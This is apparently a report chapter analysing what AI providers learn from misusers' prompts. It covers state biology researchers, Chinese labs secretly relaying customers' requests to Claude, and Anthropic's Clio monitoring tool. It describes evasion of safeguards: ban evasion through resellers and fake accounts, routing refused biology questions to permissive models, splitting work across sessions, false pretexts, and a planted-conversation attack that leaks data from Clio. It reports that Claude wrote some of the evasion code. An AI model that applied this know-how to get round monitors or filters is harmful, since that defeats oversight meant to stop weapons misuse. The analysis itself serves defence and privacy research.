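Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use private ones, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. There are more ordinary explanations, such as Claude being better at the work. But if she is right, a provider's files will overrepresent operators who want attention as well as those who are careless.

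Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers the complaint about indicators by including them for most of the hacking and influence operations. It gives none for the weapons and biology cases, where it relies most on what operators wrote. Indicators would not settle those cases anyway, because a domain or a server address can't show whether a self-described procurement manager in Moscow had that job. A simpler improvement would be for Anthropic to state in every case how it first found the operator and which facts it knows only because the operator said so.

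## The biology researchers who asked for vague wording

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all rest partly on what the researchers wrote or uploaded. But the researchers also tried to hide. All of them got around Anthropic's ban on users in their countries, several used accounts that were hard to trace, and one asked Claude to be vague about the subject of the work. If operators are learning to disclose less, these cases are a good place to look for signs of it.

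The word "operator" may be unfair to these scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and some of their work could lead to new medicines.

### The toxin researcher

One researcher used Claude in several projects to redesign toxins by computer for a national research program. The stated aims were largely therapeutic, which is plausible because doctors treat migraines with tiny amounts of the highly lethal botulinum toxin. But the work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a hemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists among the greatest epidemic threats.

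Every quarter, the researcher wrote a progress report with Claude's help and told it to describe the toxin and the viral protein vaguely. Anthropic still learned roughly what both were, presumably because the researcher had to be more precise when asking for scientific help.

The vague wording was probably meant for the people who would read the reports. Anthropic doesn't explain why the researcher wanted it, but the researcher may have been protecting a secret project, or just unpublished results that a rival could steal. Either way, Anthropic learned from the instruction which parts of the work the researcher considered sensitive. It would not have learned this from a plainly worded report.

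Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through because the company designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the researcher in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not have to decide whether the research was harmful.

### The platform that came back

The platform that Anthropic found behind the chikungunya grant application used a zero data retention service to hide what its scientists wrote, and this worked fairly well. But its developers used Claude for their own programming outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. In those conversations they described their business, and mentioned that their academic customers were sensitive to Claude's refusals. They also built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

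The developer returned within days of the ban and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists were still reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention. The developer also changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test to check that questions Claude would normally reject never reached it.

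This is the clearest published case of an operator responding to safeguards by showing the provider less. But Claude wrote much of the new code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. So Anthropic learned that the biology questions were going elsewhere, though it could no longer see all of them.

Anthropic also learned more about the virus research after the ban than before. Claude helped edit write-ups of the work, and Anthropic inferred from them that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The write-ups emphasized functions the altered virus had lost instead of those it had gained. That could be an accurate description of the experiments or a way to make them sound safer, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

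### Three more cases and a 30-day search

The other researchers also revealed a lot, even though they used accounts meant to hide who they were. One was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks through a rented US server and a privacy-focused email service. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged to have provided mainly clerical help. But labels on the researcher's virus genome data suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus. A government would probably care more about knowing that than about knowing the researcher's name.

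Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for one of them in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Applicants for that kind of funding can hardly leave out the laboratory, and this customer described a state-associated laboratory, its high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses.

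The last researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and wrote software to optimize them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the toxins could also cause paralysis because of the targets they act on. Anthropic learned from information the researcher shared with Claude that the project was part of a state-supported program.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many did, or how it connected the users to the institutions. If it relied on what the researchers typed, it probably missed others.

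### Does openness mark an amateur?

Anthropic argues that openly malicious intent is often a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. Sophisticated actors know AI companies look for misuse, so they ask for help that seems beneficial. This is easy in biology because much of the field is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon.

The people asking may not know what their work is for. The Soviet program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers to produce biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and later defected, described scientists who learned the program's purpose only after a promotion. Such a scientist would have no bad intent for a provider to find, even if it read everything the scientist wrote.

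The argument is probably right about someone who announces a plan to poison people. It is much less convincing as a prediction that capable organizations will keep quiet about themselves, because several told Claude a great deal. The Iranian propaganda offices named themselves, and the Emirati operation's master file listed its intended recipients. A user in China was gathering information about American microwave weapons with research methods that Anthropic judged good enough for a state intelligence service. That user described themselves as a defense intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three.

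A local Chinese state security bureau went further and had Claude help write a staff manual on using AI. The manual included a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus, so anyone who used the prompt would have begun by disclosing whom the work was for. The bureau also asked for details of protests abroad, such as the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

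These users did not think they were confessing to anything. The Iranian offices regarded propaganda as a religious duty, and the Chinese bureau was doing its assigned job. Anthropic's argument is about people who admit to bad intentions, but most of the useful disclosures in its report came from people describing work that seemed normal to them. An organization can be very good at intelligence work and still not see a chatbot as a security risk.

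Nobody can test the argument properly with published cases, because the actors who hid best are not in them. The argument could also lead investigators to treat a harmless-sounding request as a sign of a clever adversary. Innocent scientists make harmless-sounding requests too, and they would have no way to clear themselves. Anthropic partly avoids this by looking at context, such as the military institute in the chikungunya application.

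### How operators have adapted

Some operators have learned to lie about their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought that the hacker who claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition had learned from Gemini's first refusal, and it found the same excuse in requests about phishing. In 2026, it was still finding hackers who told Gemini false stories about security research. A lie like this hides the user's purpose, but the user still has to describe the system they want to attack.

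Others divide their work, as the weapons developers in Yemen did. They hid what their software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Despite their secrecy, the developers asked Claude about their failed rocket test. They had also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, so they may have less reason to ask Claude about the next failure.

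Access has become more anonymous too. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a growing set of tools that pool accounts from several AI companies, register new ones automatically and disguise the browser. A provider may then see many people's requests coming through one account, or one person's requests spread across many accounts. The prompts are just as informative, but it is harder to tell which ones came from the same person.

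Many operators also use more than one model. In October 2025, OpenAI noticed that a likely Russian operation it had disrupted before was using ChatGPT again to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. By February 2026, OpenAI was warning that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. The worst case for a provider is an operator running a model on its own computer, as in the Chinese electronic warfare and Malian surveillance cases.

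Much of the concealment in these cases is aimed at the public, though, and to hide something from the public an operator may have to tell the assistant about it. The Emirati operator had Claude write speeches for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and required that neither speech mention the Emirates. Anthropic could tell from that instruction which country the operator wanted to keep out of view, while listeners in Geneva would have learned nothing from the omission. Anthropic lists better operational security as a trend among propagandists, but several of its examples are of this kind, such as removing codenames from documents before delivery, so they are weak evidence that operators disclose less to Claude.

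### Why operators keep disclosing

By February 2026, OpenAI had been publishing reports on misuse for two years, including one that covered the "Sneer Review" performance review. Yet in June 2026, it reported that the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators were still using ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Scammers have been just as slow to change. Staff of the second Cambodian network used ChatGPT for internal announcements and disciplinary matters, as OpenAI had seen in earlier scam networks.

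This shows that publicity has not ended disclosure, but it may still have had an effect. OpenAI doesn't know whether these operators had read its reports, and operators who learned to keep quiet are much less likely to appear in its next report.

Operators also have good reasons to keep giving context, most importantly that the assistant is less useful without it. The toxin researcher could ask for a vague progress report, but could not get much help redesigning a protein without describing it. Someone who wants help with a failed rocket test has to say what the rocket did.

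The people who write the prompts often aren't the ones who worry about security. A clerk in a propaganda office has a report due and wants it to read well. If the report exposes the operation, the organization suffers most of the damage, and the clerk may never hear about it. A security officer could forbid foreign chatbots, but the reports would take longer and somebody would probably use one anyway.

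Being caught may also have few consequences. The chikungunya developer lost a few days. Staff of a state security bureau have no reason to fear arrest by their own government, and a ban is mainly a nuisance if they can open a new account. They would have more reason to be careful if disclosure regularly led to sanctions, exposed names or lost contracts.

These incentives suggest that hackers who work for intelligence services or extort companies will probably be the first to stop revealing who they are. They think constantly about detection, and the criminals among them can go to prison if they live in or travel to a country that would arrest them. They may have started already. Anthropic doesn't clearly say in any of the six hacking cases in its report that the hackers' own words or files showed who they were, though this may partly reflect how Anthropic writes about hacking. Their agents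 will expose servers and targets for longer, because an attack needs both.

Scientists and weapons engineers who run into refusals should come next. They learn immediately which subjects cause trouble, and some can move the sensitive part of the work to another model. People who buy goods in violation of sanctions have a strong reason to be discreet, but they must tell the assistant what they want to buy and where it should go. Propaganda offices and scam compounds will probably be last. Their staff, often junior, use assistants for large amounts of routine writing, and the organizations seem to lose little when an account disappears.

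### What drug dealers did after police read their messages

Nobody seems to have measured how operators behave after a provider exposes them. The nearest well-documented parallel is how criminals reacted when they learned that police had been reading their messages.

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with organized criminals until European police broke into the network and exposed it in 2020. Police had made 6,558 arrests by June 2023, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation. Yet after the exposure, many users moved to a similar service, Sky ECC, which had about 170,000 users. Eurojust reported that police were monitoring about 70,000 of them by mid-February 2021.

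The same thing happened after American authorities shut down Sky's parent company, Sky Global, in March 2021. The number of active users of ANOM, a rival phone secretly run by the FBI, rose from 3,000 to 9,000. Many criminals changed phones and kept talking, although some gangs had been more careful. According to SecurityWeek, they divided their business between networks, with drug shipments on ANOM and money on another service.

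These figures count the people who turned up on the next network but leave out those who gave up on phones. A study of online drug markets gives a better idea of how individuals adapted. In summer 2017, the FBI shut down a market called AlphaBay, and many of its users fled to Hansa Market, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and turned off the encryption of private messages to read details such as street addresses. Then they closed it and announced what they had done.

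van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined all 220 sellers who registered on the forum of a third market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They used a search engine for such markets to look up each seller's username and encryption key, which buyers use to recognize a seller they trust. They could trace 131 of the sellers to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Of these:

- 66% kept both their username and their key;
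- 20% changed only the key;
- 8% changed only the username;
- 6% changed both, but left some other trace, such as an old email address.

The other 89 sellers appeared to be new. Some may have been beginners, but van Wegberg and Verburgh suspected that many were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities, because the number of "new" sellers grew after the police announcement while arrivals from Hansa stopped. The share of the 220 sellers who took evasive measures was between about 20%, if all 89 were new, and about 61%, if all 89 were experienced sellers under new identities.

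That range is wide, and the study covers only the first few weeks. It also relied on a search engine that has since closed, so nobody can repeat it in the same way. But even the high estimate means that about 39% of the sellers changed nothing visible after police had shown that they could take over a whole market. The fear that police had read everything probably changed behavior more than the closing of a market did, since many AlphaBay sellers reappeared under recognizable identities.

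Many drug sellers did not adapt even though they risked prison, so operators who risk only a ban from an AI assistant should adapt even less. But a seller who takes a new name loses a reputation built over years, while an operator who opens a new Claude account loses almost nothing. The most likely result is therefore many new accounts whose users keep describing their work, much as the chikungunya developer did.

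The parallel with EncroChat is imperfect because operators have a more private alternative. An operator who runs a model on their own computer can be fairly sure that OpenAI isn't reading the prompts, whereas criminals who left EncroChat could not know whether police were reading the next network. As such models improve, more operators will be able to leave OpenAI without losing much help.

### What publishing teaches operators

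Providers publish these cases partly to warn others. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development, and it argues that learning of such research early gives governments time to act. Biosecurity officials can learn from its cases that researchers in state programs want American models and use covert resellers to get them.

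Those researchers can learn from the same report that Anthropic read their grant applications and noticed a request for vague wording. But operators can learn more quickly from refusals and bans. Google's capture-the-flag hacker learned from a single refusal, and the chikungunya developer built a test around refusals. An operator who is banned also learns that something went wrong, though not what. Compared with this constant feedback, an English-language report published a few times a year is probably a minor source of information, at least for operators who already meet refusals.

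A published case may matter more to the offices whose requests Claude fulfils without complaint. They get no warning from the model, so the case could be their first sign that somebody reads their work reports. A provider can reduce this risk by saying that it relied on the operator's own words without identifying the document or phrase that gave the operator away. Readers could still judge the evidence, but providers may be reluctant to leave out the vivid details that get their reports into the news.

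News coverage can also do harm. Anthropic wrote that the scientists had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), kept some of the doubt with the word "possible", but Campbell's (2026), *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, dropped it. Stories like these could make honest scientists less open about legitimate work, which would make it even harder for a provider to distinguish them from dishonest ones.

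### What could replace disclosure

If operators do stop explaining themselves, providers can still observe their behavior. Anthropic traced logins for the orthopoxvirus account to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Tens of thousands of messages also passed through the account in a few days, far too many for one scientist. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure behind services that pool AI accounts. Signals like these don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they reveal little about purpose, since one relay in an unsupported country may carry both a student's homework and a virologist's grant application.

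Identity checks could help with part of this problem. A phone number is a weak check, since some hackers use software that claims to automate text-message verification. A job at a laboratory is much harder to fake, but confirming it takes effort and excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. That check makes sense for requests like altering a virus, but there is very little reason to require it for help with a cover letter.

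For biology, Anthropic prefers to combine filters on the most dangerous content with trusted access programs, in which verified users get capabilities that others don't. It reasons that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, so it can't allow all beneficial research while blocking all harmful research. The company says it would also need to retain some data to notice misuse, which would give up part of the privacy that zero data retention offers.

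The filters' great advantage is that they work whether or not the user is honest. They confined the bird flu researcher to weak models without relying on an admission. Filters are less useful for work like the toxin and venom projects, where blocking everything suspicious would also block drug discovery.

Trusted access is a sensible answer for that middle ground, but the five cases also show its limits. The bird flu researcher had a credible institution and the orthopoxvirus application came from a real state-associated laboratory, so both might pass a simple credential check. A scientist in a program like Biopreparat could pass a thorough one and honestly describe the work as defensive. A provider could exclude whole countries, as Anthropic largely does now, but most of the 35 or so research efforts Anthropic found were ordinary civilian science, and those researchers would lose access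 because of the few that were not.

Providers should also check the companies that resell access. The chikungunya scientists kept reaching Claude through zero data retention partners after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts. A provider that agrees not to keep a partner's prompts should at least require the partner to know who its customers are, since otherwise neither company may be able to find out who sent them.

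## The Kimi and DeepSeek users whose prompts reached Anthropic

In 2026, using a Chinese assistant did not always keep an operator's prompts from American companies. Anthropic's September report accuses Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, and its rival DeepSeek of silently passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought a Chinese model was answering them, but the answers came from Claude, and Anthropic could read their prompts.

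Some of these customers worked on military or police surveillance. Others were engineers and office workers doing nothing wrong.

### How the relays worked

Over a ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority to Claude Opus. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent about six a day, which would have looked like light use by an ordinary customer. Moonshot displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

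DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers who used its models through coding agents such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run on other companies' models, and relayed the requests of some of them to Opus. A third company, Xiaomi, apparently answered its customers with its own models, but saved their conversations and replayed them to Claude to produce training data.

Nobody has published the number of people affected. A coding agent can send dozens of requests for a single task, so Moonshot's 300,000 requests may have come from far fewer customers. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. These totals cover each company's whole effort to copy Claude, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges came from customers. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot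 AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) nevertheless describes them all as user inputs.

It's unclear whether the customers knew. Anthropic says flatly in its overview that Chinese companies rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission, but it says in its account of Moonshot that it doesn't know whether the company told its customers.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not respond to an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company had commented publicly by September 22.

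### What Anthropic saw

The most sensitive material came from a Kimi user who Anthropic thinks was likely affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The user loaded data on one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in the southwestern Chinese city of Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities and institutes linked to a state electronics group. Anthropic doesn't say who the person was or why anyone was tracking them.

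One DeepSeek user was an IT worker handling data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The user's requests contained working login details for a government database. In another case, engineers were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, including a tool that uses national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

Other users revealed business secrets. An engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and live credentials from several Chinese companies. An employee of a Chinese technology company used DeepSeek to analyse documents on the specifications, organization and strategic aims of a flagship AI program. The conversations Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

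Some of Xiaomi's users may have been in Europe or the United States, because they reached its models through routing services that are popular there. Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed. But IT之家's *Claude等AI失宠* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of US companies' weekly use on OpenRouter, a large routing service, since February, with a peak of 46%. Lower prices were a major reason.

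The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek relayed Lindy's requests, and other companies can also host DeepSeek's models. But a company that left Anthropic to save money could still have had its prompts sent to Anthropic.

### People who never chose the provider

The police-linked ChatGPT user and the Iranian propaganda offices chose the company that could read their prompts, and they broke its rules. Kimi's customers, even the user with the Chengdu footage, had no agreement with Anthropic, so the usual justification for reviewing conversations, that users accept the provider's terms when they sign up, doesn't apply to them. People who ran DeepSeek's models in Claude Code had presumably accepted terms for that program, but they had still chosen another company's model.

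Anthropic probably also had less evidence about who these people were. The account details and network addresses it received would have belonged to the relays, so it must have based its judgement about the PLA mainly on the surveillance data and the request.

The relays also show that people who avoid American providers may still have their prompts read by one. The Chengdu user chose a domestic service, as a careful security officer might have recommended. The relay would have been hard to notice because the answers appeared under Kimi's name. Running a model locally, as the Chinese electronic warfare developer sometimes did, would have kept the data from both Kimi's provider and Anthropic.

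Unlike the people in most of Anthropic's cases, Moonshot's customers appear in the records whether or not they said anything suspicious, so a random sample of the relayed prompts could help researchers learn how often people disclose an employer or a password. But this would mean reading the messages of many innocent people who never agreed to it.

### China's investigation

The clearest government response has come from China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the country's internet regulator was investigating the two companies. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had not decided on any penalty by September 22.

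Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of Western coverage by the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The officials reportedly feared that the relays had exposed military, police and corporate data to the United States.

Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude was much larger, but the regulator isn't focusing on it. This suggests that the regulator is more worried about leaked data than about copying. Dellinger notes that the investigation began just before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States and might also be a diplomatic gesture of good faith.

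The regulator can presumably demand the companies' records, so its findings would be a valuable check on Anthropic's account if it ever published them. An investigation by itself does not confirm that account.

### What Anthropic may fairly do with the prompts

Anthropic is roughly like someone who has received a stranger's mail. The recipient did nothing wrong by receiving it and may have to open some of it to find out where it came from, but shouldn't treat the contents as their own.

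Anthropic is clearly entitled to detect the relays, because the companies were using its service through fraudulent accounts. Much of this work requires only account data. Investigators would have to read some prompts to confirm that they came from real customers, but a small sample should be enough.

Anthropic should also block a relay quickly, even if it would normally trace the proxy accounts to an organization first. Each day it waits, it receives more of strangers' private documents.

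Warning the people affected is harder because Anthropic may not know who most of them are, though some of Xiaomi's replayed conversations contained contact details. The companies whose credentials reached Claude through Kimi had a strong claim to a private warning, since they could have changed those credentials. The published report is a poor substitute because it doesn't name the companies, so they can't tell whether they need to act.

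Few people would expect an American company to warn a Russian defence agency, but Anthropic should still not use that agency's login details or give them to someone who might.

The person tracked in Chengdu may have needed a warning more than anyone. But even if Anthropic could identify them, a message from an American AI company might convince whoever was watching that the person was a spy.

Once Anthropic has documented a relay, it has little reason to keep most of what came through it. It could keep the account records and a small sample with names removed, in case the companies dispute its findings. It should delete the passwords, internal documents and surveillance data, as data protection rules may require anyway. Anthropic doesn't mention warnings or deletion in its account of the relays, though it may have done both.

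Publishing was probably right, because customers would otherwise have had little chance of learning about the relays. But a public warning only needs to describe the kinds of data that leaked. Anthropic also gave the city, the types of sites near the cameras and the question the user asked. Chinese officials with access to Moonshot's records could probably identify the user from those details. The engineer who pasted in other companies' credentials could be in trouble too, though nothing suggests they did anything worse than program carelessly.

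The details may have helped the warning get attention. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story of the investigation, wrote that the regulator focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report. Still, the mention of "military surveillance data" would probably have alarmed Beijing just as much without the city's name.

### When a government should be told

The case for telling a government is strongest when a prompt shows that someone is in danger. If a Kimi user had asked for help planning to abduct a dissident, Anthropic could hardly justify ignoring the request on the grounds that the user meant to ask a Chinese company. The dissident's safety would matter far more than the user's lack of consent.

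Defence is a less convincing reason, because almost anything about a rival's military could be useful for defence, so the argument would justify handing over nearly everything. American officials would no doubt like to know how the PLA tracks people, and some of that knowledge might help protect exiles or diplomats. American intelligence agencies might also value a list of cameras outside Chinese military sites, but that list would do nothing for the person being tracked.

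Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the report's cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It doesn't say whether this included prompts from the relays.

### Commercial rivalry

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It had already publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude in February (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

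The accusation about relays is that Claude itself answers users' prompts, whereas a company that trains on Claude's answers builds its own model to do so. Anthropic's account of the relays is also more specific than a general claim of copying, because it gives a count of requests and describes individual users. Outsiders still can't check it without records from one of the companies involved.

The rivalry is also a problem because the prompts contained documents about a flagship AI program, which a competitor would want to read. Anthropic doesn't say who inside the company could see them. At a minimum, it should keep such documents away from the staff who build and sell Claude, and let someone outside the company verify this.

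### Is Anthropic acting as an intelligence service?

Moonshot and DeepSeek sent these prompts to Anthropic, which did not hack anyone to get them. But Anthropic then chose to examine what some of the two companies' customers were doing, judge whether one of them belonged to a foreign army, and publish the result. In its discussion of the biology cases, Anthropic describes what it learns from users much as a spy agency could describe its own work. It writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value, and that AI providers can see threats that governments can't.

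In democracies, spy agencies normally have a legal mandate and answer to legislators or courts. An AI company can decide for itself which foreign secrets to study and whom to tell. If officials came to depend on information from the relays, the company would also have a reason to leave the relays open.

Anthropic could reply that private companies have investigated foreign spies for years. Microsoft, for example, published research on the Russian hackers who attacked hotel guests. But security firms often find spying on the computers of customers who want it found, while Anthropic learned about the Chengdu surveillance from the prompts of someone who had never dealt with the company.

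Anthropic should be willing to look at prompts that arrive through a relay, since some could reveal an attack or a threat to someone's life. But using them as a general source of intelligence about China would support the Chinese regulator's reported fears and give Claude's own customers abroad a reason to wonder what Anthropic does with their secrets.

Anthropic could answer much of this objection by committing in advance to use relayed prompts only to stop the relay and to protect people from specific, serious harm. It should also publish how often it gives such prompts to governments, and to which ones.

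## Clio and the choice of how closely to read conversations

Anthropic has to decide what to store, and who may read it, before it knows which users are operators. If its staff read everything, they would read the private conversations of millions of innocent people. But Anthropic needed some stored records to compare the toxin researcher's reports with the science behind them and to search 30 days of activity for biology projects.

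Since 2024, Anthropic has used a tool called Clio that reads conversations and shows people only descriptions of what large groups of users are doing.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, described the method in December 2024. It works like this:

1. A small model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of messages.
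2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
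5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree. They can colour the map to show, for instance, where Claude refused most often.

In one example from a public dataset, a user asked how to make a father character in Minecraft. Clio put the request in a group called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

The method is also cheap enough for providers to have software read a large share of what people type. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

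The details that the first step removes include the disclosures most useful for finding operators. That step might have summarized the Iranian cultural official's nine-part portfolio as "draft planning documents for a cultural organization", leaving out the ministry's name. An investigator would still have to open the conversation to learn who the user was.

### Testing its accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics they had chosen in advance. Clio sorted 94% of them into the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, which investigators care about most, it sorted 84% correctly. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations for the test.

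People also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out user requests, though they tended to keep the most harmful ones.

To test privacy, the researchers followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the first summary, the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions contained such information. A Claude model did the checking. It scored 98% on a separate test, but it might overlook the same kinds of detail as the models that wrote the summaries.

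Later research suggests this worry is justified. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations. They planted conversations designed to make the system reveal what a particular patient had said. An attacker who knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The model meant to catch private information missed nearly all of these leaks.

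The attack worked much less well on larger datasets, and with 100,000 conversations it did barely better than an educated guess based on what the attacker already knew. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because an attacker would not know when Anthropic was sampling or what it was asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send huge numbers of conversations. Alibaba's campaign of more than 151 million exchanges shows that this part of the attack is realistic for a large organization.

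Simple precautions can help keep easily recognised secrets out of group summaries. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted such secrets in conversations and found them in 50 of 52 group summaries. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting text that matched certain patterns stopped all the measured leaks. Pattern matching would not reliably remove medical histories, though, because they have no fixed format.

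Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes Urania, a stricter approach that adds randomness so that no single conversation can have much influence on the results. Annamalai and colleagues found that, at a strict enough setting, Urania resisted their attack much better than Clio's checks did, but the added randomness makes the results less informative. Urania would also be a poor way to look for a lone operator, since it is designed to stop any one person's conversation from showing in the results.

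### Looking for misuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the output back to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy results therefore apply only to Clio as a research tool. Anthropic's promise that Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour likewise covers only its use for aggregate insights.

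Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the search for misuse exposed a network of automated accounts in September 2024. The accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts showed that they were working together to produce spam. Clio also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the conversations before Anthropic removed the accounts.

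All of these cases involve many similar conversations. The operator in Bangladesh, with 29 accounts and a steady output of fake news, might stand out in the same way. The police-linked ChatGPT user, with one account and a monthly report to edit, probably would not. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Clio has also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's other safeguards. Its classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job seekers' résumés, apparently because the résumés contained so much personal information. The classifiers had also failed to flag many translations of sexually explicit text.

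### Clio since 2024

In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published the results of a pilot with outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic (2026) says it passes groups of conversations that break its rules to its Safeguards team as standard practice, so research on ordinary users can also start an investigation.

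Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify somebody from the results. They couldn't, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover an attacker who plants conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. If a researcher asks the model what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in the ordinary ones too. A group's title can therefore be a good reason for investigating further, but it is not evidence against anyone in the group.

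### Other ways to find operators

Clio is one of several methods, and a provider can combine them:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Whose conversations people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on every message | A plainly dangerous request | An attack split into harmless-looking pieces | Nobody's, unless someone reviews the flags |
| Human review of flagged accounts | Context, including what users disclose about themselves | Anyone the classifiers missed | Those of flagged users, many of them innocent |
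| Search for a known actor | Accounts that share a server, phrase or phone number with the actor | Operators nobody has noticed yet | Those of the suspect and a few people who resemble them |
| Clio, when looking for misuse | Many accounts doing the same thing | A lone operator | Those of users in suspicious groups |
| No retention | Requests that a classifier blocks immediately | Patterns over days or weeks | Nobody's |

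Classifiers are fast, and they work even if the provider stores nothing. Anthropic now uses them to block requests such as ransomware development on its most capable models. But some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that doesn't store messages can't connect them. Guru and colleagues also found that the most dangerous hackers often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used, but differed in how they got Claude to combine those techniques into a whole attack.

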